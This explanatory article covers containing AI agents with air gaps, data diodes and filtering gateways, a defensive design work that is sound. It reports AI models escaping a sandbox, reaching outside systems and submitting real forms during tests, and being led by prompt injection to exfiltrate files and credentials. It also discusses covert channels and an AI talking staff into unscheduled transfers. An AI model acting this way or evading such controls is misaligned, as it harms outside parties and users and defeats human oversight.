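# Air gaps and filtering gateways: limiting an AI system's network access

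## What a network boundary around an AI system is for

A network boundary is the combination of hardware, software and rules that determines which data can pass between an AI system and the rest of the world. Operators use one for containment, which means preventing the system from having unintended effects outside its environment. The strictest kind is an air gap, where the system has no network connection to the outside. Data then crosses only on media that people carry, such as disks, or through a one-way link (also called a data diode), which is hardware that lets data flow in one direction and has no physical return path. Operators can instead keep a network connection and route all traffic between the system and the outside through a gateway, a separate machine or service that can block traffic.

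AI agents have made network boundaries a practical concern. An agent is a language model (a program that generates text) connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that its output triggers actions on real computers. An agent with an open internet connection can read anything public, send messages, fill in forms and log in to services. The network boundary determines which of these things the agent can do.

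### One request, from the model to a website and back

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent why a program fails with the newest version of a software library. The model behind the agent is a very large file of numbers, called weights, running on specialised processors in a data centre. It produces only text, but developers have trained it to write some of that text in a fixed format known as a tool call. Here, the tool call is an instruction to fetch the library's documentation page. An ordinary program around the model, often called the harness, reads the tool call and carries it out.

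The harness does this inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, such as a container or virtual machine, where the AI's code runs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the usual limits: the code can see only part of the file system, has limited network access, and gets no passwords or keys unless someone has explicitly granted them. Sandboxes differ in strength. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, the core of an operating system, but containers on one machine share a kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a single flaw in it exposes all of them.

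Inside the sandbox, the fetch command opens a connection, and the operating system splits the request into packets, small units of data usually no larger than about 1,500 bytes. These packets are outbound traffic, or egress, because they are leaving the AI's environment. The sandbox's network rules allow them to go only to the gateway.

The gateway checks the destination against an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or operations, and refuses everything else by default. Such lists can be short. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents whose allowlist covers the download servers of one version of Linux, a few large public repositories of code and models such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and a handful of companies that sell access to models. The entries are normally domain names because the numeric addresses behind them change. If the documentation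 site is on the list, the gateway forwards the request; otherwise, it blocks the request and the model receives an error message.

The website's reply is inbound traffic, data coming into the AI's environment. It arrives at the gateway as another series of packets and passes into the sandbox, where the harness adds it to the model's input as text. The model then writes more text, which may be the answer for the programmer or another tool call. A long task can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

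Even a request to read a web page sends data out, because the site's owner receives the page address, which the model wrote. A gateway is effective only if traffic has no other route. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* warns that a sandbox stops giving complete protection as soon as one tool can communicate through an unfiltered channel. Designers therefore start by blocking all traffic. In the reference design of *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), the rules deny traffic in both directions, then reopen three paths for the agent: to the service that looks up addresses, to the gateway, and to an explicit list of outside hosts, which typically holds only the model's own server. The sandbox where the agent runs code usually has no outside access. A task that needs the internet goes through a gateway that inspects the traffic, and a person or an automated reviewer must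 approve it.

### Four goals and two directions

A network boundary around an AI system can have four purposes: to stop the system from harming outside systems, to stop someone (possibly the AI itself) from taking the model's weights or private data, to keep out material that is hostile or reveals answers to its tasks, and to keep the system ignorant of matters it could misuse. A boundary that works well for one purpose can be useless for another.

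An AI system harms outside systems through the traffic it sends out. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found three incidents in which Claude had reached outside organisations' systems during tests of its hacking ability. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company disclosed milder cases in October, including some in which Claude had submitted real web forms. Submitting a form may take only a packet or two, so limiting the amount of outbound data does little to prevent harmful actions. Whoever runs the gateway has to know what each request would do at the other end. Turchin (2021) doubted in *Catching Treacherous Turn* that internet access could ever be read-only, because browsing consists of constantly sending commands to other machines, so a gateway may not be able to simply permit reading and forbid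 writing.

Theft also relies on outbound traffic, and the volume of that traffic matters a good deal, at least for weights. Turchin observed that a system of several petabytes could not easily leak at current internet speeds, while one of a few gigabytes could. A connection capped at one megabit per second would need about three months to send one terabyte. It would send a stolen password in well under a second, so the cap protects weights but not small secrets. The thief could be the AI, a spy or a dishonest employee. In 2024, OpenAI described measures to protect weights in *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*. The weights sit on the model's servers, while the agent's code runs in the sandbox, so a boundary around the sandbox alone does not protect the weights.

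Inbound traffic can carry hostile material. A web page can contain text written to redirect any agent that reads it, and a downloaded software package can contain malicious code. The harm often occurs through outbound traffic, when the misled agent sends a customer's files to the page's author, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* treats limits on outbound traffic as the most direct defence against that kind of theft. Those limits don't help with inbound material that reveals test answers, though. If a test question and its solution are both on a public website, a model with web access can score well by looking the solution up, and its developers learn nothing about its ability.

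A network boundary can also keep a system ignorant by blocking inbound material, even if that material is accurate and written in good faith. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) lists material to withhold, including personal information about the researchers, books on psychology and salesmanship, and manuals for the software and hardware on which the AI runs. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) calls the problem "information in-leaking" and says that facts about the outside world could help a confined AI find weaknesses in it. A boundary can only partly keep a system ignorant, because whatever was in the training data is already inside.

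A one-way link meets some of the goals of a network boundary but not others. If it only carries data inward, the system can receive the whole web but send nothing back. This blocks harmful requests and theft over the network, but lets in hostile pages and manuals. A link that only carries data outward keeps new material out but leaves a route for stolen data.

### Training, evaluation and use

How much network access an AI system needs depends on what people are doing with it. During training, developers adjust the model's weights as it works through enormous numbers of practice tasks, many of which require code libraries or reference pages. The model is also least predictable during this stage. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* noted in October 2026 that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. That month, the company announced that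 it would no longer give its frontier (most advanced) models any internet access during training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) linked the decision to a series of incidents. Developers can train a model without a connection if they supply an offline web, a stored and indexed copy of web pages that the model browses instead of the live internet.

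Live internet access has fewer benefits during evaluation, which means testing what a model can do or tends to do. It lets the model look up the answers, and in a test of hacking skill it lets the model attack real companies instead of dummy targets. Evaluators may also switch off other protections to see the model's full ability. The Claude models in the July incidents ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally adds to guard against misuse, so protection depended more on the network boundary. By October the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern.

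Customers, however, buy agents largely for what they can do on live systems, and a coding agent that cannot download the current version of a library is a poor product. Developers of commercial agents therefore restrict access without removing it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two approaches. Agents like OpenAI's Codex run each task in its own cloud sandbox with network restrictions, while Anthropic's Claude Code lets the user choose how much the agent may do without approval, from everything to nothing.

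Use by a laboratory's own staff fits neither pattern well, because the model is unreleased but the work is real. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this internal use as a separate stage between research and release. Sandboxes are the main safeguard during research, but the emphasis shifts to alignment tests and close monitoring once staff begin to use a model.

### From Lampson's confinement problem to confined AI

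The theory is older than any of these systems. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program, the "service", on a shared computer. Computer scientists already knew how to stop the service from reading files that the customer had not opened to it. Lampson asked the harder question of how to stop it from passing information to anyone except its caller, including data it had properly received, and called this the confinement problem. Part of the difficulty is that the customer sees no sign of a leak, whereas a computing error produces wrong results.

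Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are files and other records that the service can write and an outsider can later read. Legitimate channels are there for good reason but can carry extra information. For instance, the service's owner must get a copy of the bill, and the amount billed can encode data. Covert channels were not meant to carry information, such as the effect of the program's activity on the speed of the shared machine. Total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program, would close all three, but Lampson called it "quite impractical". He proposed weaker rules instead. Any untrusted program that the confined program calls must be confined too, the customer must determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and the supervising system must enforce the customer's specification. Where enforcement is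 too burdensome, the customer can settle for a limit on how much a channel carries. A strict format for bills, for example, cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

Lampson's problem covers only one of the four goals, preventing data theft. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, extended it to AI in response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked how to "leakproof" a machine of more than human intelligence. Yampolskiy aimed to prevent harm to humanity, but claimed only that a better confinement protocol might delay the harm while people benefited from the machine. In a later essay for general readers, *The AI containment problem*, he restated Lampson's rules and called secure long-term confinement unlikely.

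Babcock and colleagues brought the discussion closer to engineering in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) and their fuller guidelines of 2017. They treated containment as a way to test an AI safely until it has better safety properties, and they asked what researchers would put up with. Light containment is cheap and convenient, and includes firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes. Medium containment costs more, but within the same order of magnitude. Heavy containment is for a superintelligent system, and may go as far as restricting output to a few yes-or-no answers. Most of the sandboxes and gateways around today's agents are light on this scale. This is a reason for unease, because Babcock and colleagues reported in 2017 that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they examined had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed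 that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* cites as a reason to harden the sandbox itself.

Turchin used nuclear power plants as a model and arranged the known proposals in four levels: safe design, active monitoring with limits on the AI's abilities, isolation from the outside world, and last-resort measures against an AI that has escaped. Turchin thought that by the time anyone depends on isolation, the other defences have most likely failed. The argument for many layers is that if each of 30 measures has a 90 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4 per cent. This holds only if the failures are independent, which seems doubtful, since an AI that can defeat one software barrier probably has skills that work on the next.

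*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) poses a harder version of Lampson's original question. It replaces the service, whose behaviour follows from a specification, with an agent that has learned its behaviour and can act strategically.

Isolating an AI system limits its usefulness. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), drawing on Chalmers, argues that confining a machine completely to a virtual world means withholding every fact about the real world, which leaves it unable to help with any real-world problem. Turchin wrote that an AI without internet access "will be useless", although the same passage suggests an old, static copy of the internet as a partial substitute. The same conflict between isolation and usefulness arises in safety research. Babcock and colleagues hoped that AI systems would one day learn what people value, but saw that the information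 needed for this is also the most useful for manipulating people. In everyday use, a coding agent without access to a documentation site has to guess from what it learned in training, but access would give it a way to send text to an outside server.

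## Air gaps and one-way links

An air gap stops a coding agent from sending text to an outside server because nothing connects the two. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) replies to a proposal to add "or wirelessly" to a standard definition that rules out physical connections. The addition matters because a machine with no cables can still have a working Wi-Fi chip.

### What disconnection removes

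Staff first remove every cable that connects the system's machines to an outside network, including easily overlooked connections such as a port for remote repairs or a printer that two networks share. Next, they eliminate wireless connections. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of rules for AI laboratories that want to protect their models from the most capable states. It bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the rooms that house the isolated network, and requires staff to physically remove or disable the wireless parts of every machine. Finally, staff remove any routes that lead outside. Routes are the entries in network equipment that determine where packets go next, and those between machines inside the gap can stay.

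The SL5 draft allows an air-gapped network to span several sites, joined by encrypted lines with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series at each connection. Outsiders could tap those lines, so isolation between sites depends on encryption as well as on the lack of a physical connection to outside networks. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance line can withstand a state attacker.

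Even a machine with no connections gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves. Researchers have shown that these can carry data, which makes them covert channels in Lampson's sense. The SL5 draft calls for shielded rooms and a conditioned power supply, and a laboratory has to plan such construction years in advance.

### Carrying a model in and results out

To set up a language model behind an air gap, someone outside downloads the weights, the program that runs them and every library that program needs, because the isolated machines cannot download a missing piece later. That person then copies everything to a drive and takes it to a staging area, a set of machines physically separate from the isolated network.

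Under the SL5 draft, automated scanners in the staging area search for malicious code and for material designed to manipulate AI models, such as poisoned training examples. Suspicious files go into quarantine, where a person reviews all of them or a sample. Software for the machines that hold the weights must also pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature. At least two authorised people must be present in the secure rooms at all times, and two people must approve critical operations on the weights.

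The scanning of drives is the weak point. Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so a hostile document can enter on an approved drive and the model may read it. The air gap still limits the damage, because a misled model has no network connection for sending files out.

Results leave by similar steps in reverse. The system writes its output to a drive, a reviewer checks the contents, and someone carries the drive out. This check is so central that the US government agency NIST, in its glossary entry for *logical perimeter*, uses "air gap" for the place where a person reliably reviews a system's output. A reviewer can read a page of text but is much less likely to find data hidden in a large program or a trained model.

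All of this takes time, and a forgotten library means another trip through the staging area. QinetiQ's *SyBard Diode*, a product page for a one-way link, describes updates behind an air gap as labour-intensive, transfers on removable media as hard to audit, and live monitoring over such media as practically impossible. QinetiQ sells the link, so it has a commercial interest in emphasising these problems.

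Some operators accept a firewalled network instead, where a cable leads outside but a rule in software or in a network device blocks the traffic. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a hospital that runs a language model behind a firewall. The firewall blocks traffic to the public internet, with narrow openings for log-ins and approved requests. The system passed all its automated tests, and monitoring detected no breach during the pilot. Staff across the hospital can use the model without anyone carrying drives, but the protection can fail if an administrator changes a rule by mistake or a flaw in the firewall lets traffic through. Neither error could connect an air-gapped system, which has no cable or radio link to the outside.

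### Links that carry data one way

A one-way link sends data in one direction without a courier. In the common optical design, a fibre runs from a light source on the sending side to a detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source and the sending side has no detector, so an attacker who took over the computers on both sides still could not send anything back through the link.

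Ordinary file transfers fail on a one-way link. When a computer sends a file over the internet, the receiver normally acknowledges the packets that arrive, and the sender repeats any that go unacknowledged. A one-way link cannot carry acknowledgements, so the sender cannot detect which packets were lost. It has to send enough extra data in advance to cover the likely losses.

*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) describes pydiode, a program that protects against lost packets by sending data twice. Its developers observed rare clusters of up to 80 lost packets at unpredictable points in a transfer. By default, pydiode therefore groups packets into chunks of 100 and sends each chunk twice. The two copies of a packet are 100 places apart, so a run of 100 or fewer lost packets cannot destroy both. Sequence numbers let the receiver put the packets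 in order. The last packets carry a digest, a short string that the sender computes from all the data and that changes if any of the data changes. If the receiver computes a different digest, the transfer has failed. The receiver cannot request another copy, so someone has to restart the transfer from the sending side.

Sending everything twice doubles the traffic, but error correction can add less. The sender computes extra packets from the data, and the receiver can rebuild the original from almost any large enough selection of the packets that arrive. If the sender added 100 extra packets to a block of 1,000, the traffic would grow by only 10 per cent, and the receiver could still rebuild the block after a loss of 80 packets. *lidi*, a free tool from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, uses error correction to send files over one-way links.

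OT Security Notes' *Data diodes* (2026) gives speeds from 10 megabits to 10 gigabits per second. A one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes to cross at the highest speed and more than nine days at the lowest, or longer if any data is sent more than once.

Buyers cannot rely on the name "data diode" to mean that a product only sends data one way. Airbus (2025) advertises a "software data diode" that gives users immediate status codes for success or error. These codes make faults easier to find, but if they report what happened on the receiving side, some information has travelled back.

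A true one-way link controls the direction of data but not its content. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) therefore lists diodes alongside many other components, including content filters, malware scanners and logging. The security manual of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, also recommends monitoring how much data crosses a diode, because a sudden change in volume can indicate malicious activity.

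### Why a useful AI needs both directions

An AI system that answers questions must be able to receive the question and return the answer. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, designed an AI terminal that runs its model locally and receives data over an inward-only broadcast link, using a receiver with no transmitting parts. They prove that a remote attacker has no network channel to the terminal. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions, since the terminal has no network interface and anyone transmitting radio signals nearby counts as a physical attacker.

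The proof also assumes that the terminal checks a signature on all incoming data before processing it. Whoever holds the signing key could still send something harmful, so the transmitter's operator must be trustworthy. The terminal's output leaves through a separate optical channel because the inward link cannot carry it. Srinivasan and Vasu, who have filed a provisional patent application on the design, consider an ordinary network connection with sending disabled a weaker alternative because it depends on correct software.

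Outward-only links work well for monitoring. An isolated training cluster could send its logs through a diode to machines in another room. The AI could not use the link to alter the stored copies, and nobody could use it to attack the cluster. But the AI partly writes the logs, so they could still carry secrets out.

Designers can install two one-way links, one in each direction. Data can then make a full round trip, so the protection comes from the checks on each path. Designers can also give each direction its own format and speed limit, such as short questions in and plain-text answers out at a capped rate. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that run trained models behind one-way links, with strict partitions and mathematically verified protocols between them. RAND thinks these facilities can be built now with existing technology. It recommends them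 for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other uses.

### Counting connections over time

An inspector who visits an air-gapped facility will almost always find no connection, even if drives cross the gap every week. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) argues that an assessment should cover every channel that ever opens, not just those open during a visit, because an attacker needs only one.

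Takashita defines two counts for a network split into halves. The instantaneous cut is the number of links that cross between the halves at one moment. The temporal cut is the number of distinct links that cross at any time during a period. A defender who doesn't know when each link is active must permanently block all of these links to keep the halves apart. In one simulated network of 16,384 nodes, the active links changed on a 14-step cycle. The instantaneous cut was zero at 13 of the 14 steps, but the temporal cut was 8,192.

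An air gap has the same pattern. Suppose staff connect three drives for one hour every Monday, one to bring in software, one to bring in documents and one to take results out. Nothing crosses the gap for the other 167 hours of the week.

| Defender's method | Result in the weekly example |
|---|---|
| Inspect at a random hour | Finds zero connections with probability 167/168, or 99.4 per cent |
| Count every channel over the week | Finds three |
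| Watch for 24 hours from a random start | Sees the transfer with probability 24/168, or 14 per cent |
| Check each drive at the known time | Needs three checks a week, but a check an hour late stops nothing |

The arithmetic is sound and fits the case of Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges after reaching its target network on removable media. But Takashita took no measurements at an air gap and acknowledges that checking media at each transfer is already normal practice. Air-gapped facilities also have the advantage of setting the timetable themselves, unlike defenders of the simulated network.

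The formulas overstate the protection because they treat a checked drive as a blocked one, when an approved drive still crosses and scanners can miss hostile material. They also ignore how much each channel can carry. By Takashita's calculation, moving from weekly to fortnightly transfers halves the average cost of defence, but if each drive then holds twice as much, the same amount of data crosses. One 10-terabyte drive a week carries as much as a connection running constantly at about 130 megabits per second, so an air gap with permissive rules on removable media does little to limit volume. Its main effect is delay. An AI that waits a week for each reply cannot probe an outside system the way a connected one can.

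The timetable protects less if the AI can influence it. Takashita shows that watching part of a cycle gives no protection when an adversary can choose when to cross after the watching ends. An AI that talks staff into an unscheduled transfer gains some of that control over timing, which is a good reason to give urgent transfers the same checks as routine ones.

Takashita's claim that network isolation does nothing to stop an agent from preserving its state is less convincing. In one session, a commercial coding agent classified its own 143 tools. They allowed six kinds of action whose effects outlast a reset, including saving to a code repository, publishing, sending messages and scheduling a future session. Removing the six tools classed as reaching the network left all six kinds of action available. Physically disconnecting the system would restrict the agent more than removing those tools,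 because publishing and messaging to the outside also need a network. But a repository and a scheduler inside the gap would still work, so the agent could leave notes for its next session.

### Air-gapped AI in government

Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, argue for air-gapped language models in national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. The Department of the Air Force's AI Accelerator sponsored the work. One of their main concerns is that cloud providers can see every query, and they cite the leak of Samsung's proprietary source code through ChatGPT. An air gap addresses this concern well because queries never leave the building. It protects less against two other risks they raise, hidden biases and prompt injection (hostile instructions in material that a model reads), because an agency can bring in biases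 with a model's weights and hostile instructions with a document.

Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reported that Palantir had introduced a product for US agencies that runs NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on air-gapped systems. Agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Open models suit an air gap because an agency can carry the model files in. *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (2025) describes a toolkit for running open models on sensitive documents at federally funded research centres. According to *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), most of the language-analysis tools that Microsoft offers as containers also work without a connection.

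Smaller organisations often settle for smaller models behind an air gap. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) tested models for reviewing government records before release, comparing Google's cloud model Gemini 2.5 Flash with Qwen3.5 9B, an open model small enough to run behind an air gap on a consumer-grade graphics processor. Qwen3.5 9B has nine billion parameters, while the largest version of the open model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) similarly used a model small enough to train and run on one graphics processor. An agency with enough money can avoid this limit by putting a whole data centre inside the gap, but it still has to bring in every software update by hand, and its models' knowledge becomes outdated between deliveries.

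AI laboratories could lose more, because they may want to train one model across several sites that constantly exchange updates. The SL5 draft requires each group of machines with access to the most sensitive weights to be in a single facility, and large transfers between these groups must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange updates on such drives once a day, but they concede that distributed training may be infeasible under their rules.

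The surroundings of an air-gapped system are often less secure than the system itself. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that US nuclear weapons systems on air-gapped networks are not immune to cyberattack. The data staging areas and AI training clusters around them often operate in less restricted spaces. Everything an air-gapped system receives passes through its staging area, so an intruder there could tamper with data before it crosses the gap.

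### Guillotine: disconnecting after an alarm

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a system that normally stays connected but can physically cut itself off. It combines specially designed chips with a hypervisor, software that runs virtual machines and controls their access to hardware. The hypervisor and the AI model run on separate processor cores, and the model's cores have no wiring to the hypervisor's memory. To use a network or a disk, the model writes a request in shared memory. The hypervisor examines the request and carries it out if it is reasonable. A detector looks for misbehaviour and can trigger a stricter level of isolation.

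| Level | What happens to the model | What happens to the cables |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Communicates through monitored channels | Stay connected |
| Probation | Faces tighter limits, extra logging or both | Stay connected |
| Severed | Loses all channels but stays powered for examination | Stay connected |
| Offline | Loses power | Machinery disconnects them, reversibly |
| Decapitation | Loses power | Machinery damages them, so staff must replace them |
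| Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical means destroys its hardware | Destroyed with the rest |

Seven administrators control the isolation levels. Five must agree to loosen the isolation, but only three to tighten it. A model would therefore need to win over five of them, either to loosen the isolation or to leave too few votes to tighten it. The hypervisor can tighten the isolation on its own but cannot loosen it. The administrators' console and the hypervisor's cores also exchange regular signals, and if one side stops receiving them, the system goes offline. This protects against an attack on the console, but it also shuts down the service when the equipment merely fails.

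Physical disconnection works even if the model has defeated the software barriers, but something has to trigger it. Mickens and colleagues do not settle how the detector should be designed, so a model that misbehaves without raising an alarm could stay connected. Disconnection also cannot recall data that has already left. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that Guillotine would raise the cost of running a model and that their case for it is speculative, because the AI systems it is meant to contain did not exist when they wrote.

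Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, presented Guillotine as a response to the lack of robust technical enforcement behind many AI safety policies. One reader replied that any AI capable of going rogue to that degree should be behind an air gap and radio shielding from the start. Such isolation would not depend on a timely alarm, but it would also cut the live connections that Guillotine is designed to keep available as long as the model behaves.

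## How a filtering gateway works

A filtering gateway also keeps the connection live, but it checks every request instead of waiting for an alarm. It runs the checks in a fixed order and blocks a request as soon as it fails one. For example, the coding agent from the first section might try to fetch a library's documentation page.

### The order of the checks

By default, the gateway blocks any traffic its allowlist does not permit, but this offers no protection if someone misconfigures the network. The three Claude incidents of July 2026 began with a misconfiguration in another organisation's test environment that left the internet open, so the models did not have to break through a barrier. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation of hacking ability. When it searched the records of its own recent tests, it found several misconfigurations that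 models had used, none of which had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

The agent asks for the documentation site by name, but packets travel to numeric addresses, so the gateway should look up the address itself. If the sandbox did the lookup, the gateway would receive only a number and could not be sure which site the agent had asked for. A lookup is also a small outbound message, because it sends the name to outside servers, so the gateway should look up only names that its rules permit.

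The gateway then checks the destination's name, numeric address and usually its port, a number that identifies the kind of service, against the allowlist. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other sites, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, so a request can start at a trusted domain and end somewhere else. The gateway therefore has to treat each redirect as a new request and repeat the checks.

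Next, the gateway identifies the session that sent the request and the owner of any password or key inside it, who may be a different party. The safest arrangement is to keep keys out of the sandbox and have the gateway attach the right one as the request leaves. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, explains that a credential can't be stolen from a sandbox that never held it, whether the risk comes from a careless user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected path to its goal.

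The gateway then checks what the request does and what it contains. Each web request has a method, such as GET to ask for a page or POST to submit data. The gateway can let the agent use GET to read a documentation page but block it from using POST to comment on that page. It can also search the request for customer records, and hold a doubtful request until a person or an automated reviewer approves it. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the gateway must be able to decrypt it to make these checks.

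The gateway then counts the bytes against a volume cap, writes a log entry and forwards the request. The log matters because isolation also keeps observers out. Companies that tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Their administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A gateway outside the virtual machine is one of the few places where staff can watch what the agent does.

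The reply comes back through the gateway, which can inspect it before it reaches the model. Anthropic uses proxies (programs that relay traffic) for this in Claude Code and Cowork, and says that a small, fast model can inspect the replies. The company prefers to inspect them as they arrive, even though this slows the agent down, because once hostile text has led an agent to send data out, the log will contain only a successful, authorised request.

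### Outside the sandbox, with rules the agent cannot edit

If a gateway runs inside the AI's environment, the AI may be able to stop, replace or bypass it. Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and uses six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still work if the agent gained full administrator control inside the machine. The other four depend on that kernel, and Anthropic deliberately keeps them minimal because it relies mostly on the outer two.

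A filtering gateway does not depend on the model's judgement, which is fairly reliable but not perfect. On a benchmark of attacks that plant hostile instructions, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1 per cent of single attempts, but in 5 to 6 per cent of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts. An agent that reads thousands of web pages a day gives attackers many attempts.

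The rules need the same protection as the gateway, because an agent that can edit its own allowlist can add any destination to it. The danger can also arise without an agent deliberately rewriting a file. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained its own settings file, and Claude Code acted on the settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic now has Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading such settings.

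Exceptions are another way to change the rules. Claude Code has a privileged process outside the sandbox that decides, command by command, whether to apply the restrictions. A persuasive hostile prompt or a tired user's click can therefore cause a command to run without those restrictions. In the first version of Cowork, no component could grant an exception. But the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine. The code that the agent runs stayed inside, behind the same network controls. The company judges that this change reduced security only slightly.

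### Data that left through an approved address

Cowork's allowlist included the address of Anthropic's own service, because the product cannot work without it. A third party reported that hidden instructions in a malicious file in the user's shared folder could lead Claude to send other files to an account the attacker controlled on that service. The gateway let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist, which is how the sandbox was designed to work.

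The repair added a proxy that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session, so a request with anyone else's key fails. The proxy also blocks requests that would make the service fetch material from elsewhere.

This proxy runs inside the virtual machine, which seems to break the rule about keeping gateways outside. Anthropic's reason is that its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, while a proxy inside the virtual machine can. But a filter on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, could also identify where each request came from, and an agent with administrator control inside the virtual machine would have a harder time reaching it.

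Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, where it used to think of the list as a filter on destinations. The agent, or whoever has misled it, can use every function behind an approved address. The coding sandbox in the first section permits GitHub and Hugging Face so that agents can download code and models. Both sites also let people open accounts and publish files, and a filter that checks only the destination cannot allow downloads without allowing these too. Even a server for software packages has many functions, as OpenAI's 2026 breach showed.

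These grants can expand without any change to the list. Anthropic warns that the owner of a remote tool can alter its behaviour at any time after a customer approves it, so approving a service in effect approves whatever its owner adds later. Operators should therefore review the list regularly and record for each entry which functions the agent needs and which accounts it may use.

Anthropic also blames its own engineering. The virtual machine software and other long-established components held up, but the allowlist proxy that the company wrote itself failed. This is a good argument for using well-tested parts, although the evidence comes from one company's products, and OpenAI's models did find an unknown flaw that let them out of a sealed sandbox.

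### Filtering by operation and by content

A gateway can filter by operation, which limits what an AI system can do with the resources it is allowed to reach. An operator could let the system download from a code repository but not upload to it, or query a database but not change it. Anthropic notes that an agent with read-only access is suitable for far more uses than one that can alter live data.

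Someone has to write these rules for every service and understand the service well enough to know which operations change something. Permitting only reads still lets data leak through the web addresses requested, and the same operation can be legitimate or harmful depending on the account. Uploading to the user's own account would have been ordinary work for Cowork, but this upload went to the attacker's account, and a filter that approved uploads in general would have allowed the theft.

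Content filters examine the data itself. Some search for patterns, such as the format of a payment card number, and others use a language model to judge the text. They can catch a secret being sent to an approved destination through an approved operation, which the other filters would let through. But re-encoding the data changes the pattern, so a pattern search can miss it, and a strict filter will also block harmless material that resembles a secret. Content filters also do not reliably recognise damaging commands, which may be short and contain nothing confidential.

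Filters can perform very differently, as an exercise at Anthropic showed in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's own defences check for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions.

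The encoding would probably have defeated a simple pattern search, and an operation filter would have treated the request as an ordinary submission of data. A destination filter would have blocked every attempt as long as the outside address was not on its allowlist. Anthropic concluded that only two defences work in this situation: outbound controls that block the request regardless of intent, and file restrictions that keep the credentials out of reach. In the Cowork case the destination filter failed, so the two incidents together are strong evidence for combining filters.

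### Fetching only addresses that are already public

A short allowlist does not suit an agent that has to research any topic a user names. OpenAI found that strict lists of trusted sites produce frequent warnings and false alarms, which can train people to click through without thinking. For ChatGPT, OpenAI instead checks whether the exact web address was already public.

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that finds public pages much as a search engine does and records their addresses in an index. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the system checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it is, the agent loads the page. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning and waits for the user to decide.

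The rule targets leaks in which the URL itself carries the data. Hostile text on a web page might lead an agent to request a URL that contains the user's email address, which the site's owner could then read in the server's logs. The user might not notice, since the request could be for an image that loads in the background. A URL composed this way is almost certainly new, so it will not be in the index. A URL that the crawler found independently of the conversation is much less likely to contain anything private.

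This works like an allowlist with a very large number of entries, each of which grants access to one page instead of a whole site. Some legitimate pages are missing from the list. A page published an hour ago may not be in the index yet, and search results may be missing because many sites create a new address for every query.

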